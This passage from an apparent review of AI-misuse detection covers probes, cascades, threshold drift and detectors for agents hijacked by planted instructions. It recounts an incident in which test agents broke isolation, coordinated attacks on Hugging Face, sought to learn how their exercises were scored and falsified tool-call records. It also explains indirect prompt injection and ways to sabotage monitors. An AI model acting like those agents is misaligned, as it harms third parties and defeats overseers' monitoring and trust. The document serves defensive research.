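The mean probe missed nearly every long attack, and the attention probe did only slightly better. MultiMax caught nearly all of these attacks but raised false alarms on 7.8% of long harmless inputs, and a version with twice as many scores raised them on 82%. Rolling means largely avoided both missed attacks and false alarms. Training an attention probe on long inputs worked slightly better still, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

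AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite and improve programs, tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one that also relies on maxima. The search used some long inputs to judge candidates, so the result is weaker evidence that a probe can handle long inputs when none were used to develop it.

Flash and Pro have lower errors than every probe in the main results of Kramár and colleagues, although they state in places that a probe outperforms all the language models. The selected probe also did worse than Flash on some attacks that were not long. It missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns (Flash missed 14%) and 42% of those disguised as stories (Flash missed 21%). It did better on known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% compared with Flash's 8.7%.

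Other studies support the maximum mainly for long texts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares ways to detect false statements in long answers. The maximum worked best in all six tests. With one model, its lead over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tests probes on texts of at most 512 tokens and reports an average AUROC of 0.952 for a probe that reads only the last token, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. The last token can work well because its activations depend on all the tokens before it.

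Learned attention can also do worse than a plain mean, as in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), where the gap was largest on long outputs. A likely reason is that positives are rare, so a probe has few examples from which to learn which tokens matter.

### Passing uncertain inputs to a language model

A cascade with two thresholds can combine a probe with a language model. It treats an input as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. The language model decides the cases in between. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's cascades, by contrast, the detector that uses less compute sends anything suspicious to the next stage and never raises an alert by itself.

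Kramár and colleagues report that sending about 8% of inputs to Flash lowered the weighted error below Flash's own 2.04%. Sending a random 8% would have given about 2.6%, close to the probe's error. The cascade does better because the probe's mistakes are concentrated among its uncertain scores, and because at extreme scores the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. Raising the share of inputs sent to Flash above the best setting increased the error.

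They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. Passing on 8% of inputs of average length would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending everything to Flash, so the one-fiftieth figure probably comes from a setting that passes on fewer or shorter inputs. An appendix gives a figure of about 3% for what appears to be the same best setting.

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% intervals of most settings overlap, and Kramár and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from how the settings rank. Flash wrongly flagged 6 of the 812 long harmless inputs. Each additional false positive would raise its weighted error by 0.05 points, so about three more would erase its lead over Pro.

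The error bars for probes and language models also measure different things. For probes, they show how much the result depends on which of 100 training runs did best on the validation data. For language models, they show the noise from the test set's limited size, which the probes' bars leave out. Kramár and colleagues also compared the cascade's settings on the test data itself, so the best setting probably looks somewhat better than it would on new data.

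### When false positive rates multiply

Suppose a system raises an alert only if two detectors both flag an input. If their errors on harmless inputs are independent, the false positive rates multiply. With rates of 1% and 0.3%, the combined rate is 0.003%, or 300 false alerts a day on the imaginary service instead of the 30,000 from the better detector alone. In general, the combined rate is

$$f_1f_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

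where $a$ is 1 if the first detector flags a harmless input and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the same for the second. The covariance is positive when both tend to make mistakes on the same inputs.

Hard negatives make this likely. Suppose 1% of harmless sessions are security questions and the rest are ordinary. The selected probe flags 6.7% of the security questions and 0.7% of the rest, while Flash flags 14.1% and 0.3%. Even if the two detectors' errors are independent within each group, there would be about 1,150 false alerts a day. Multiplying the overall rates predicts only about 330, because it ignores that both detectors flag security questions more often. More than 80% of the 1,150 would come from the security questions. If the detectors also tend to flag the same security questions, the number would be higher.

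The same correlation helps recall when both the probe and Flash must flag an attack. Each missed 8.6% of short attacks. Requiring both flags would catch 83.6% of short attacks if their misses were independent, and 91.4% if they missed exactly the same attacks.

In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the probe can also raise alerts without the language model, so improving the language model cannot remove every false alarm. If 0.01% of harmless sessions scored above the upper threshold, the probe alone would raise 1,000 false alerts a day at the imaginary service.

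### Fixed thresholds after a model update

A probe depends on the internal activations of one model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens when an operator updates the model but keeps the probe and its threshold. They trained simple mean probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then ran the unchanged probe on the next version of the model. They tested 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, two of them on two datasets each, for a total of 18 cases.

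The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cases where the old version was a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions. In the other nine cases, mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results.

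The false positive rate rose most when the instruction-following version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. It went from 1.01% to 15.12%, which on the imaginary service would mean 1.5 million false alerts a day instead of 100,000, while recall rose from 40% to 79%. The opposite happened between two later Mistral versions, where the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been and recall fell from 74% to 37%. An operator who tracked only the number of alerts could mistake this second change for an improvement.

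As with Canale's malware detector, the problem barely showed in AUROC, which changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 cases. If harmless scores follow a normal curve, raising all scores by 1.3 standard deviations leaves AUROC unchanged but, at a fixed threshold, increases the false positive rate from 1% to 15%. Real updates also changed the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim could use the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores to reproduce the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 comparisons, and in 77% of the 22 where the rate had changed substantially.

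The same idea gives a check that needs no new labels. An operator keeps the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold $T$ and runs them through the updated model. If their mean score moves from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_1$ and their standard deviation from $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_1$, the estimated change in the false positive rate is

$$\frac{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

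where $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution above $z$. Across many layers of the models, this check caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and raised a false warning in 10% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught 2%. Simply counting how many stored prompts the probe now flags worked about as well, catching 94% with false warnings in 11%.

Setting a new threshold on the stored prompts brought the false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in the first nine cases. A new threshold doesn't necessarily restore recall, which for the Mistral update ended at 35%, below the original 40%. The stored prompts must also resemble current traffic, and a target far below 1% requires many more prompts than the thousand that Shire and Kim used.

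The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. Shire and Kim replaced ten of the prompts with the harmful ones that the probe scored highest. These filled the top 1%, so the new threshold was above the score of every harmless prompt. The probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

An attacker who controls the update can do more selective damage. In three of five attempts, Shire and Kim made a model whose probe missed more prompts from one category of harm, without triggering the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. Testing the probe on a small set of secret, labelled harmful prompts revealed the drop in detection each time.

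### Detecting a change in the traffic

Traffic can also change while the model and detector stay the same, and an operator rarely has stored prompts that represent the new traffic. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that watches only a classifier's scores. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

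$$D = \max_x\big|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)\big|$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$. The monitor raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds nearly all the peaks recorded on streams without a shift.

Leong ran 800 tests with four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift, such as paraphrased prompts and real jailbreaks. Each test used a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. In 86.8% of the tests, the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With the shorter window, the monitor took about 40 prompts on average to detect the shift. All 800 shifted streams eventually caused an alarm, so the failures were all due to false alarms.

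The false alarm rate was between 2% and 10% per stream of 500 prompts, depending on the classifier. With one prompt per session, the imaginary service has 20,000 such streams a day, so it could get roughly 400 to 1,900 false warnings of a shift daily. When Leong added code, creative writing and general conversations to the harmless prompts, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on this mixed traffic reduced it to 2.6%.

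The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so the tests show that the monitor detects a sudden increase in harmful prompts, but not that it detects a drop in a classifier's accuracy. In 38 of 40 tests, a monitor of a classifier's scores failed to detect jailbreaks designed to get low scores from that classifier. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can also react to changes that don't matter. When Shire and Kim applied one to stored harmless prompts after model updates, it detected 97% of the harmful changes in the false positive rate but raised false warnings in 46% of the other cases.

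Rare misuse is far too infrequent for such a monitor to detect. In Leong's simulation, about 20% of prompts had to come from the shifted group before the monitor caught 80% of shifts. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a shift when 4% of prompts came from that group, after about 930 prompts, but it raised false alarms constantly in one run on mixed traffic. If 1 in 100,000 prompts is misuse, only about one in a thousand 100-prompt windows contains any. A single prompt can change $D$ by at most 0.01, while the alarm threshold for one of the classifiers was 0.29.

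## Hijacked AI agents detected from their tool calls

Google DeepMind's probes are designed to detect users who ask for help with an attack. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as web browsers and payment services. It can also attack something its user never mentioned. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so detectors had no earlier examples to learn from.

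OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity exercises, some of them impossible to solve as intended, and meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of the records. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the exercises.

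Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an anomaly detector that uses a language model to sort alerts, and says that a combination of several signals revealed the attack. A monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual account activity in the company's research systems on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. An OpenAI tool had already detected agents scanning the network on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI closed some of the gaps, but the managers responsible did not recognise the importance of the messages between agents. The detectors had worked both times, but staff had no earlier case to compare the alerts with.

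METR's main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, most of which OpenAI had found with a keyword search for the message board. To check how much the search had missed, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. It concluded that its transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Even if it had found the agents behind all 100 messages, the 95% lower confidence bound on coverage would be about 97%. The check also couldn't be used to find agents that communicated only elsewhere.

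The transcripts were also too long for people to read, so METR relied on AI agents to review them, though it describes these agents as often unreliable. The reviewing agents found falsified records of tool calls in 96 transcripts, about 7%, and missed several more cases. METR saw only small and obvious tests of such tampering, but a detector that relies on tool calls needs records that the monitored agent can't alter.

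Messages from other agents redirected some of these agents, though no outside attacker had taken any of them over. METR notes that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. An outsider can exploit the same weakness by planting text where an agent will read it.

### How a planted instruction redirects an agent

At each step, an AI agent writes a short thought, chooses a tool and fills in the arguments. It then receives a result, called the observation, which it reads before choosing the next step. Language models have no firm boundary between data and instructions, so an instruction hidden in an email or web page can replace the user's task. This attack is called indirect prompt injection.

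The agent's trace is the recorded sequence of steps. In this invented example, a user has asked an agent to pay the month's invoices:

| Step | Tool call | Observation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List unpaid invoices | Two invoices | Benign |
| 2 | Open the first invoice | An invoice with a planted instruction to pay a different account | Injection point |
| 3 | Pay an account the user never mentioned | Payment complete | Hijacked |
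| 4 | Open the second invoice | An ordinary invoice | Benign |

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a collection of traces for training and testing detectors, labels hijacks as partial, full or delayed. In a partial hijack, the agent serves the attacker for one or two steps and then returns to its task. In a full hijack, every later step serves the attacker. In a delayed hijack, the agent continues with its task for a while before acting on the planted instruction.

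Many attacks fail or succeed only in part. In one test of web agents, cited by Pinjari and Saint-Germain, planted instructions diverted agents in up to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16%. A detector of hijacked agents therefore has to recognise what the agent did, not just find a planted instruction in the trace.

### The two benchmarks

AgentDrift has 12,536 traces covering email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote all of them. They include 4,000 benign traces, 5,536 successful attacks, 1,500 attacks that the agent resisted and 1,500 hard negatives. *DriftNet* (2026), which describes a detector trained on this collection, gives two examples of hard negatives: an email with a genuine security warning, and an audit address inside the user's own organisation. The language model that Pinjari and Saint-Germain used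 to check their data also misclassified such cases.

They trained a simple logistic regression on surface features, mainly to show that such features are not enough to detect attacks. It caught 55.4% of attacks overall, but 88.0% of full hijacks, 23.1% of delayed ones and 8.2% of partial ones. Full hijacks make up 57% of the attacks and about 90% of those it caught, so the overall recall is a poor guide to how well it detects the other two kinds.

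*AgentDojo* (2024) is a test environment in which agents carry out realistic tasks while reading planted text. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), it simulates office work, banking, travel booking and team chat, and puts the planted text where untrusted data would naturally appear. A program then checks, for example, whether the agent actually transferred money.

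Abbasi and colleagues used both benchmarks to test what ordinary evaluations of trace detectors leave out. They first audited eleven such evaluations. In test sets with both normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. No evaluation varied that share, and six didn't test the detector on data from a second source.

### What the detectors read

Abbasi and colleagues assume that a detector scores each session once, after it has finished, and that an alert sends the session to an analyst. Recall therefore counts hijacks found afterwards, not hijacks prevented. They compared six designs:

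- The behaviour detector is a logistic regression on ten measures of a session, such as the number of calls and of different tools.
- The combined detector adds the number of calls to each tool.
- The sequence detector is a small recurrent network that reads the tool names in order, along with the ten measures.
- The embedding detector turns each step, including its arguments and observation, into a vector that represents its meaning. It follows the design of *DriftNet*.
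- The word detector is a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the whole trace.
- The monitor is AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta that asks a language model whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. The model sees the request and the tool calls but no observations, so it never reads the planted text.

The first five trained on AgentDrift, with thresholds set to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. The monitor needed no training and flagged a session if it flagged any step. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with the openly available Llama 3.3 70B and with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

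### A high AUROC with mostly false alerts

These results are from AgentDrift's test traces, with precision calculated for a log in which 2% of sessions are hijacked. The embedding detector's precision is estimated from its rounded error rates.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
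| Sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Embedding | 0.998 | 79.6% | 0.1% | over 90% |
| Words | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 77% |
| Monitor, Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Monitor, Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The combined detector has a precision of 7.6%, with about 12 false alerts for every true one. Of 1,000 sessions, 20 are hijacked, and the detector catches 77.1% of them, or about 15. It also flags 19.2% of the other 980, or about 188.

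If only 0.1% of sessions are hijacked, 10,000 sessions contain ten hijacks. The detector catches about eight and raises 1,918 false alerts, so precision falls to 0.4%. On the imaginary service, where positives are rarer still, it would raise 1.9 million false alerts a day, and only about one alert in 25,000 would be true.

The mix of negatives matters too. The combined detector flags 11.8% of benign traces but 38.7% of hard negatives. If hard negatives make up a share $h$ of the harmless sessions, its false positive rate is

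$$f = 0.118\,(1-h) + 0.387\,h$$

About 27% of the negatives in the test were hard, which gives the 19.2% in the table. At a 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision would be 11.7% with no hard negatives and 3.9% with only hard negatives. If 1% of the harmless sessions in a real log were this confusing, precision would be about 11.5%, so the published mix probably understates this detector's precision in real use. Even with no hard negatives, there would be more than seven false alerts for every true one.

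The combined detector also flagged 21.8% of the attacks that agents resisted. Abbasi and colleagues leave resisted attacks out of these precision figures, although AgentDojo's recorded runs contain more than twice as many failed attacks as successful ones. An analyst might still welcome an alert about a failed attack, because it reveals a web page or mailbox that somebody has tampered with.

### What happens when the tools are new

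Organisations keep adding tools, so an agent in use will call some that were not in the detector's training data. Abbasi and colleagues define "tool coverage" as the share of test calls that use a tool from the training data. They hid a random selection of tool names in the test traces to lower coverage without changing anything else.

With full coverage, the combined detector has an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.830 for the behaviour detector. The combined detector's AUROC falls to 0.853 at 78% coverage, 0.825 at 48%, 0.800 at 23% and 0.787 when every tool is unknown. The behaviour detector stays at 0.830 because it doesn't use tool names. The sequence detector is the best of the three with full coverage, but it falls behind the combined detector somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage. A team that tested only on familiar tools would therefore choose the sequence detector, which is the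 worst of the three when most tools are new.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False positive rate, all known | False positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| Sequence, with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The rankings reverse because unknown tools give the detectors inputs that training never covered. The combined detector's log-odds are

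$$w_{\text{tools}}\cdot z_{\text{tools}} + w_{\text{behaviour}}\cdot z_{\text{behaviour}} + b$$

where each $z$ is a set of features rescaled to have an average of zero. If a session uses only unknown tools, all its tool counts are zero. After rescaling, $z_{\text{tools}}$ is then the same for every such session, and the first term becomes a constant.

A constant can't help rank sessions, so the ranking depends on the behaviour weights alone. These weights were fitted to work together with the tool counts, and on their own they do worse than the behaviour detector's weights. The constant also harms detection at a fixed threshold, because the detector flags far more sessions, both with and without attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues held out all the tools of one domain, the constant was between 1.65 and 1.90, which multiplies the predicted odds of an attack by five to seven compared with an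 average training session.

The sequence detector has a special input that stands for any unknown tool. No training trace contained an unknown tool, so the network was never trained to handle this input. In the held-out domains, the input raised the detector's log-odds for harmless sessions by 6.5 on average compared with training.

To repair the detectors, Abbasi and colleagues included unknown tools in the training data. For the sequence detector, they used a form of dropout that gave each tool name in the training traces a 0.2 probability of being replaced with "unknown". The detector then handled missing names without performing worse on familiar tools. For the combined detector, they added a second copy of the training set with all tool counts set to zero, which made its rankings in the held-out domains almost identical to the behaviour detector's. However, dropout doesn't make tool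 names useful where all of them are new. The behaviour detector still had a slightly higher AUROC than the repaired sequence detector in all five held-out domains.

Fixed thresholds failed in held-out domains even for the embedding detector, which has no untrained inputs because it can place a new tool name near others with a similar meaning. In three of the domains its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6%, and in the other two its recall fell to 34.5% and 62.0%. Its AUROC was still at least 0.904 in every domain, so the ranking can stay good when a fixed threshold stops working, as with probes after a model update.

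Setting a new threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain reduced the combined detector's average false positive rate to between 22% and 31%, but the sequence detector's recall fell to between 12% and 27%.

### Detectors that learned how the data were made

Abbasi and colleagues then tested the detectors trained on AgentDrift on 2,294 successful attacks and 392 harmless sessions recorded in AgentDojo. They also trained detectors with the same designs on AgentDojo and tested them on user tasks left out of training.

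| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embedding | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the transferred detectors did better than chance. Only 7.5% of the tool calls in AgentDojo use a tool from AgentDrift, but new tools can't fully explain the failure, because the word and embedding detectors had worked well on new tools within AgentDrift. A detector trained on similar data can separate attacks from harmless sessions on AgentDojo, as the second column shows.

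The near-perfect word detector had mostly learned wording that came from how each dataset was made. In AgentDrift, each category of trace came from its own template. The token "2026" occurs in 74% of benign training traces, 85% of failed attacks and only 5% of successful attacks, although the year has nothing to do with hijacking. Removing all digits hardly changed the AUROC, because many other words also indicate the category.

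Most attacks in AgentDojo can be detected from their wording alone. Five fixed phrases occur in 99.6% of successful attacks and in no harmless session, so a rule that looks for them has an AUROC of 0.998. The same phrases occur in 94.7% of failed attacks, so the rule detects AgentDojo's usual attack text whether or not the attack succeeded, and it would miss an attack worded differently.

A high score on either benchmark is thus weak evidence that a detector recognises hijacking. The same applies to the scores of published detectors, including *DriftNet*, whose reported F1 on AgentDrift is 0.983. The benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definitions of success, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure.

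Attackers can also influence some of what these detectors read, because the text they plant is part of the trace. Abbasi and colleagues found that changes an attacker can make could sharply lower recall, though they didn't test whether the altered attacks would still redirect an agent. Only one of the eleven audited evaluations tested its detector against attackers who adapt to it.

### A monitor that needs no examples

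The monitor did transfer to AgentDojo, where its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. This is probably because it checks whether each action serves the user's request, which means the same thing in any dataset. Abbasi and colleagues say their results are consistent with this explanation but don't claim to have shown it. Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind, so these scores could be somewhat too high.

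With Llama, the open model, the monitor flagged 90.0% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 9.6% of its alerts would be correct. With Claude, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones, so 32% of its alerts would be correct at the same hijack rate (95% interval 20% to 59%). Part of the 3.8% comes from requests that Claude refused to answer, which the monitor counts as alerts. Claude's advantage did not hold on AgentDrift, where its precision was only 5.4%.

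The monitor was better than the word detector trained on AgentDojo at telling successful attacks from failed ones. It flagged 21.2% of AgentDojo's failed attacks with Llama and 6.3% with Claude, while the word detector flagged 30.8%.

Long sessions could make the monitor's false alerts much more common, because one flagged step is enough to flag the whole session. AgentDrift traces average about six steps, and with Llama the monitor wrongly flagged 22.1% of the harmless ones. If errors at different steps were independent, the false positive rate would be about 4% per step, and a harmless session of 50 steps would raise an alert almost 90% of the time. Errors within a session are probably related, so the real figure should be lower, but a monitor for long-running agents needs to be tested on long sessions.

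OpenAI tried a similar approach on records from the July incident. Its auto-review system uses a second model to check tool calls that need elevated permissions before they take effect. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every session tested. This is encouraging because the system had not been active during the incident, but the experiments measured recall on one known attack, not how often the system would interrupt harmless work.

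### Harmless prompts about security

Another defence checks text for planted instructions before the model reads it. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven such detectors, with particular attention to harmless prompts that discuss security or resemble instructions. One example is a request for help writing instructions that make a legal research tool resist hijacking.

The best detector they trained, based on the small language model DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in it. It also flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts on security-related topics from public collections, and 48.1% of 600 harmless prompts that the researchers had written to resemble attacks. If 5% of a service's harmless prompts were like those from the public collections, that 5% would cause more than half of the service's false alerts.

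Moving the threshold didn't solve this. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest false positive rate on the public security-related prompts was 22.6%, averaged over five training runs. In one run, about a third of the hard negatives scored at least 0.9, the same range as real attacks. A simple keyword filter found only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of the hard negatives, so security vocabulary alone evidently causes many false alerts.

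Shire and Kim then added 419 hard negatives, written in the same style as the 600 test prompts, to the training data. The false positive rate on the test prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on prompts from public collections it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. Adding 100, 200 or 300 examples made no clear difference to the rate on the public prompts either. The detector had apparently learned to recognise the researchers' style of harmless prompt. A team that writes its own hard negatives for both training and testing could therefore believe it had fixed a problem that remains on real traffic. Shire and Kim didn't test whether hard negatives taken from the public collections would help.

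As with trace detectors, precision falls as attacks become rarer. At the false positive rate for ordinary prompts, it drops from 89.3% when one in ten prompts is an attack to 7.0% when one in a thousand is. More security-related traffic would lower precision further.

The tests covered only single prompts in English, from attackers who did not adapt to the detector. Shire and Kim warn that their hard negatives are a stress test and can't be used to predict a particular service's false positive rate. They recommend reporting false positives on hard negatives alongside F1, and including harmless prompts about security in the data used to choose a threshold. They also recommend matching the detector to its expected traffic and the consequences of each kind of error, and checking both missed attacks and false alerts when the subject or format of the text changes.

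### Recommendations for testing trace detectors

Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations:

- Report AUROC together with AUPRC and precision at stated attack rates, such as 1% to 10%.
- State the mix of negatives behind every precision figure, and give recall for each pattern of attack.
- Report tool coverage, and include a test in which many tools are new.
- Fix thresholds without using test data, and train with dropout on tool names if new tools are likely.
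- Test a simple word-based detector to see whether surface text gives the answer away, and change the features that attackers can influence.
- When a detector fails on a second benchmark, train the same design on that benchmark to find out whether the task can be learned there.
- Test released monitors in the same way, using their own decision rule.

Their evidence for some of these points is narrower than the list suggests. AgentDrift's domains share no tools, so holding out a domain is an extreme test. When they held out one AgentDojo setting at a time, the combined detector did not consistently perform worse than the behaviour detector. They tested transfer in only one direction, between one pair of benchmarks. Their embedding detector is a reimplementation, so its results don't apply directly to *DriftNet*. They also ran Meta's monitor without the input classifier that normally accompanies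 it.

The suggested attack rates of 1% to 10% may also be too high for many logs, but the benchmarks are too small to support claims about much lower rates. By the $3/n$ rule, a detector that flagged none of AgentDojo's 392 harmless sessions could have a false positive rate of almost 0.8%. If one session in 1,000 were hijacked, the detector could then raise about eight false alerts for every true one, even if it caught every hijacked session.
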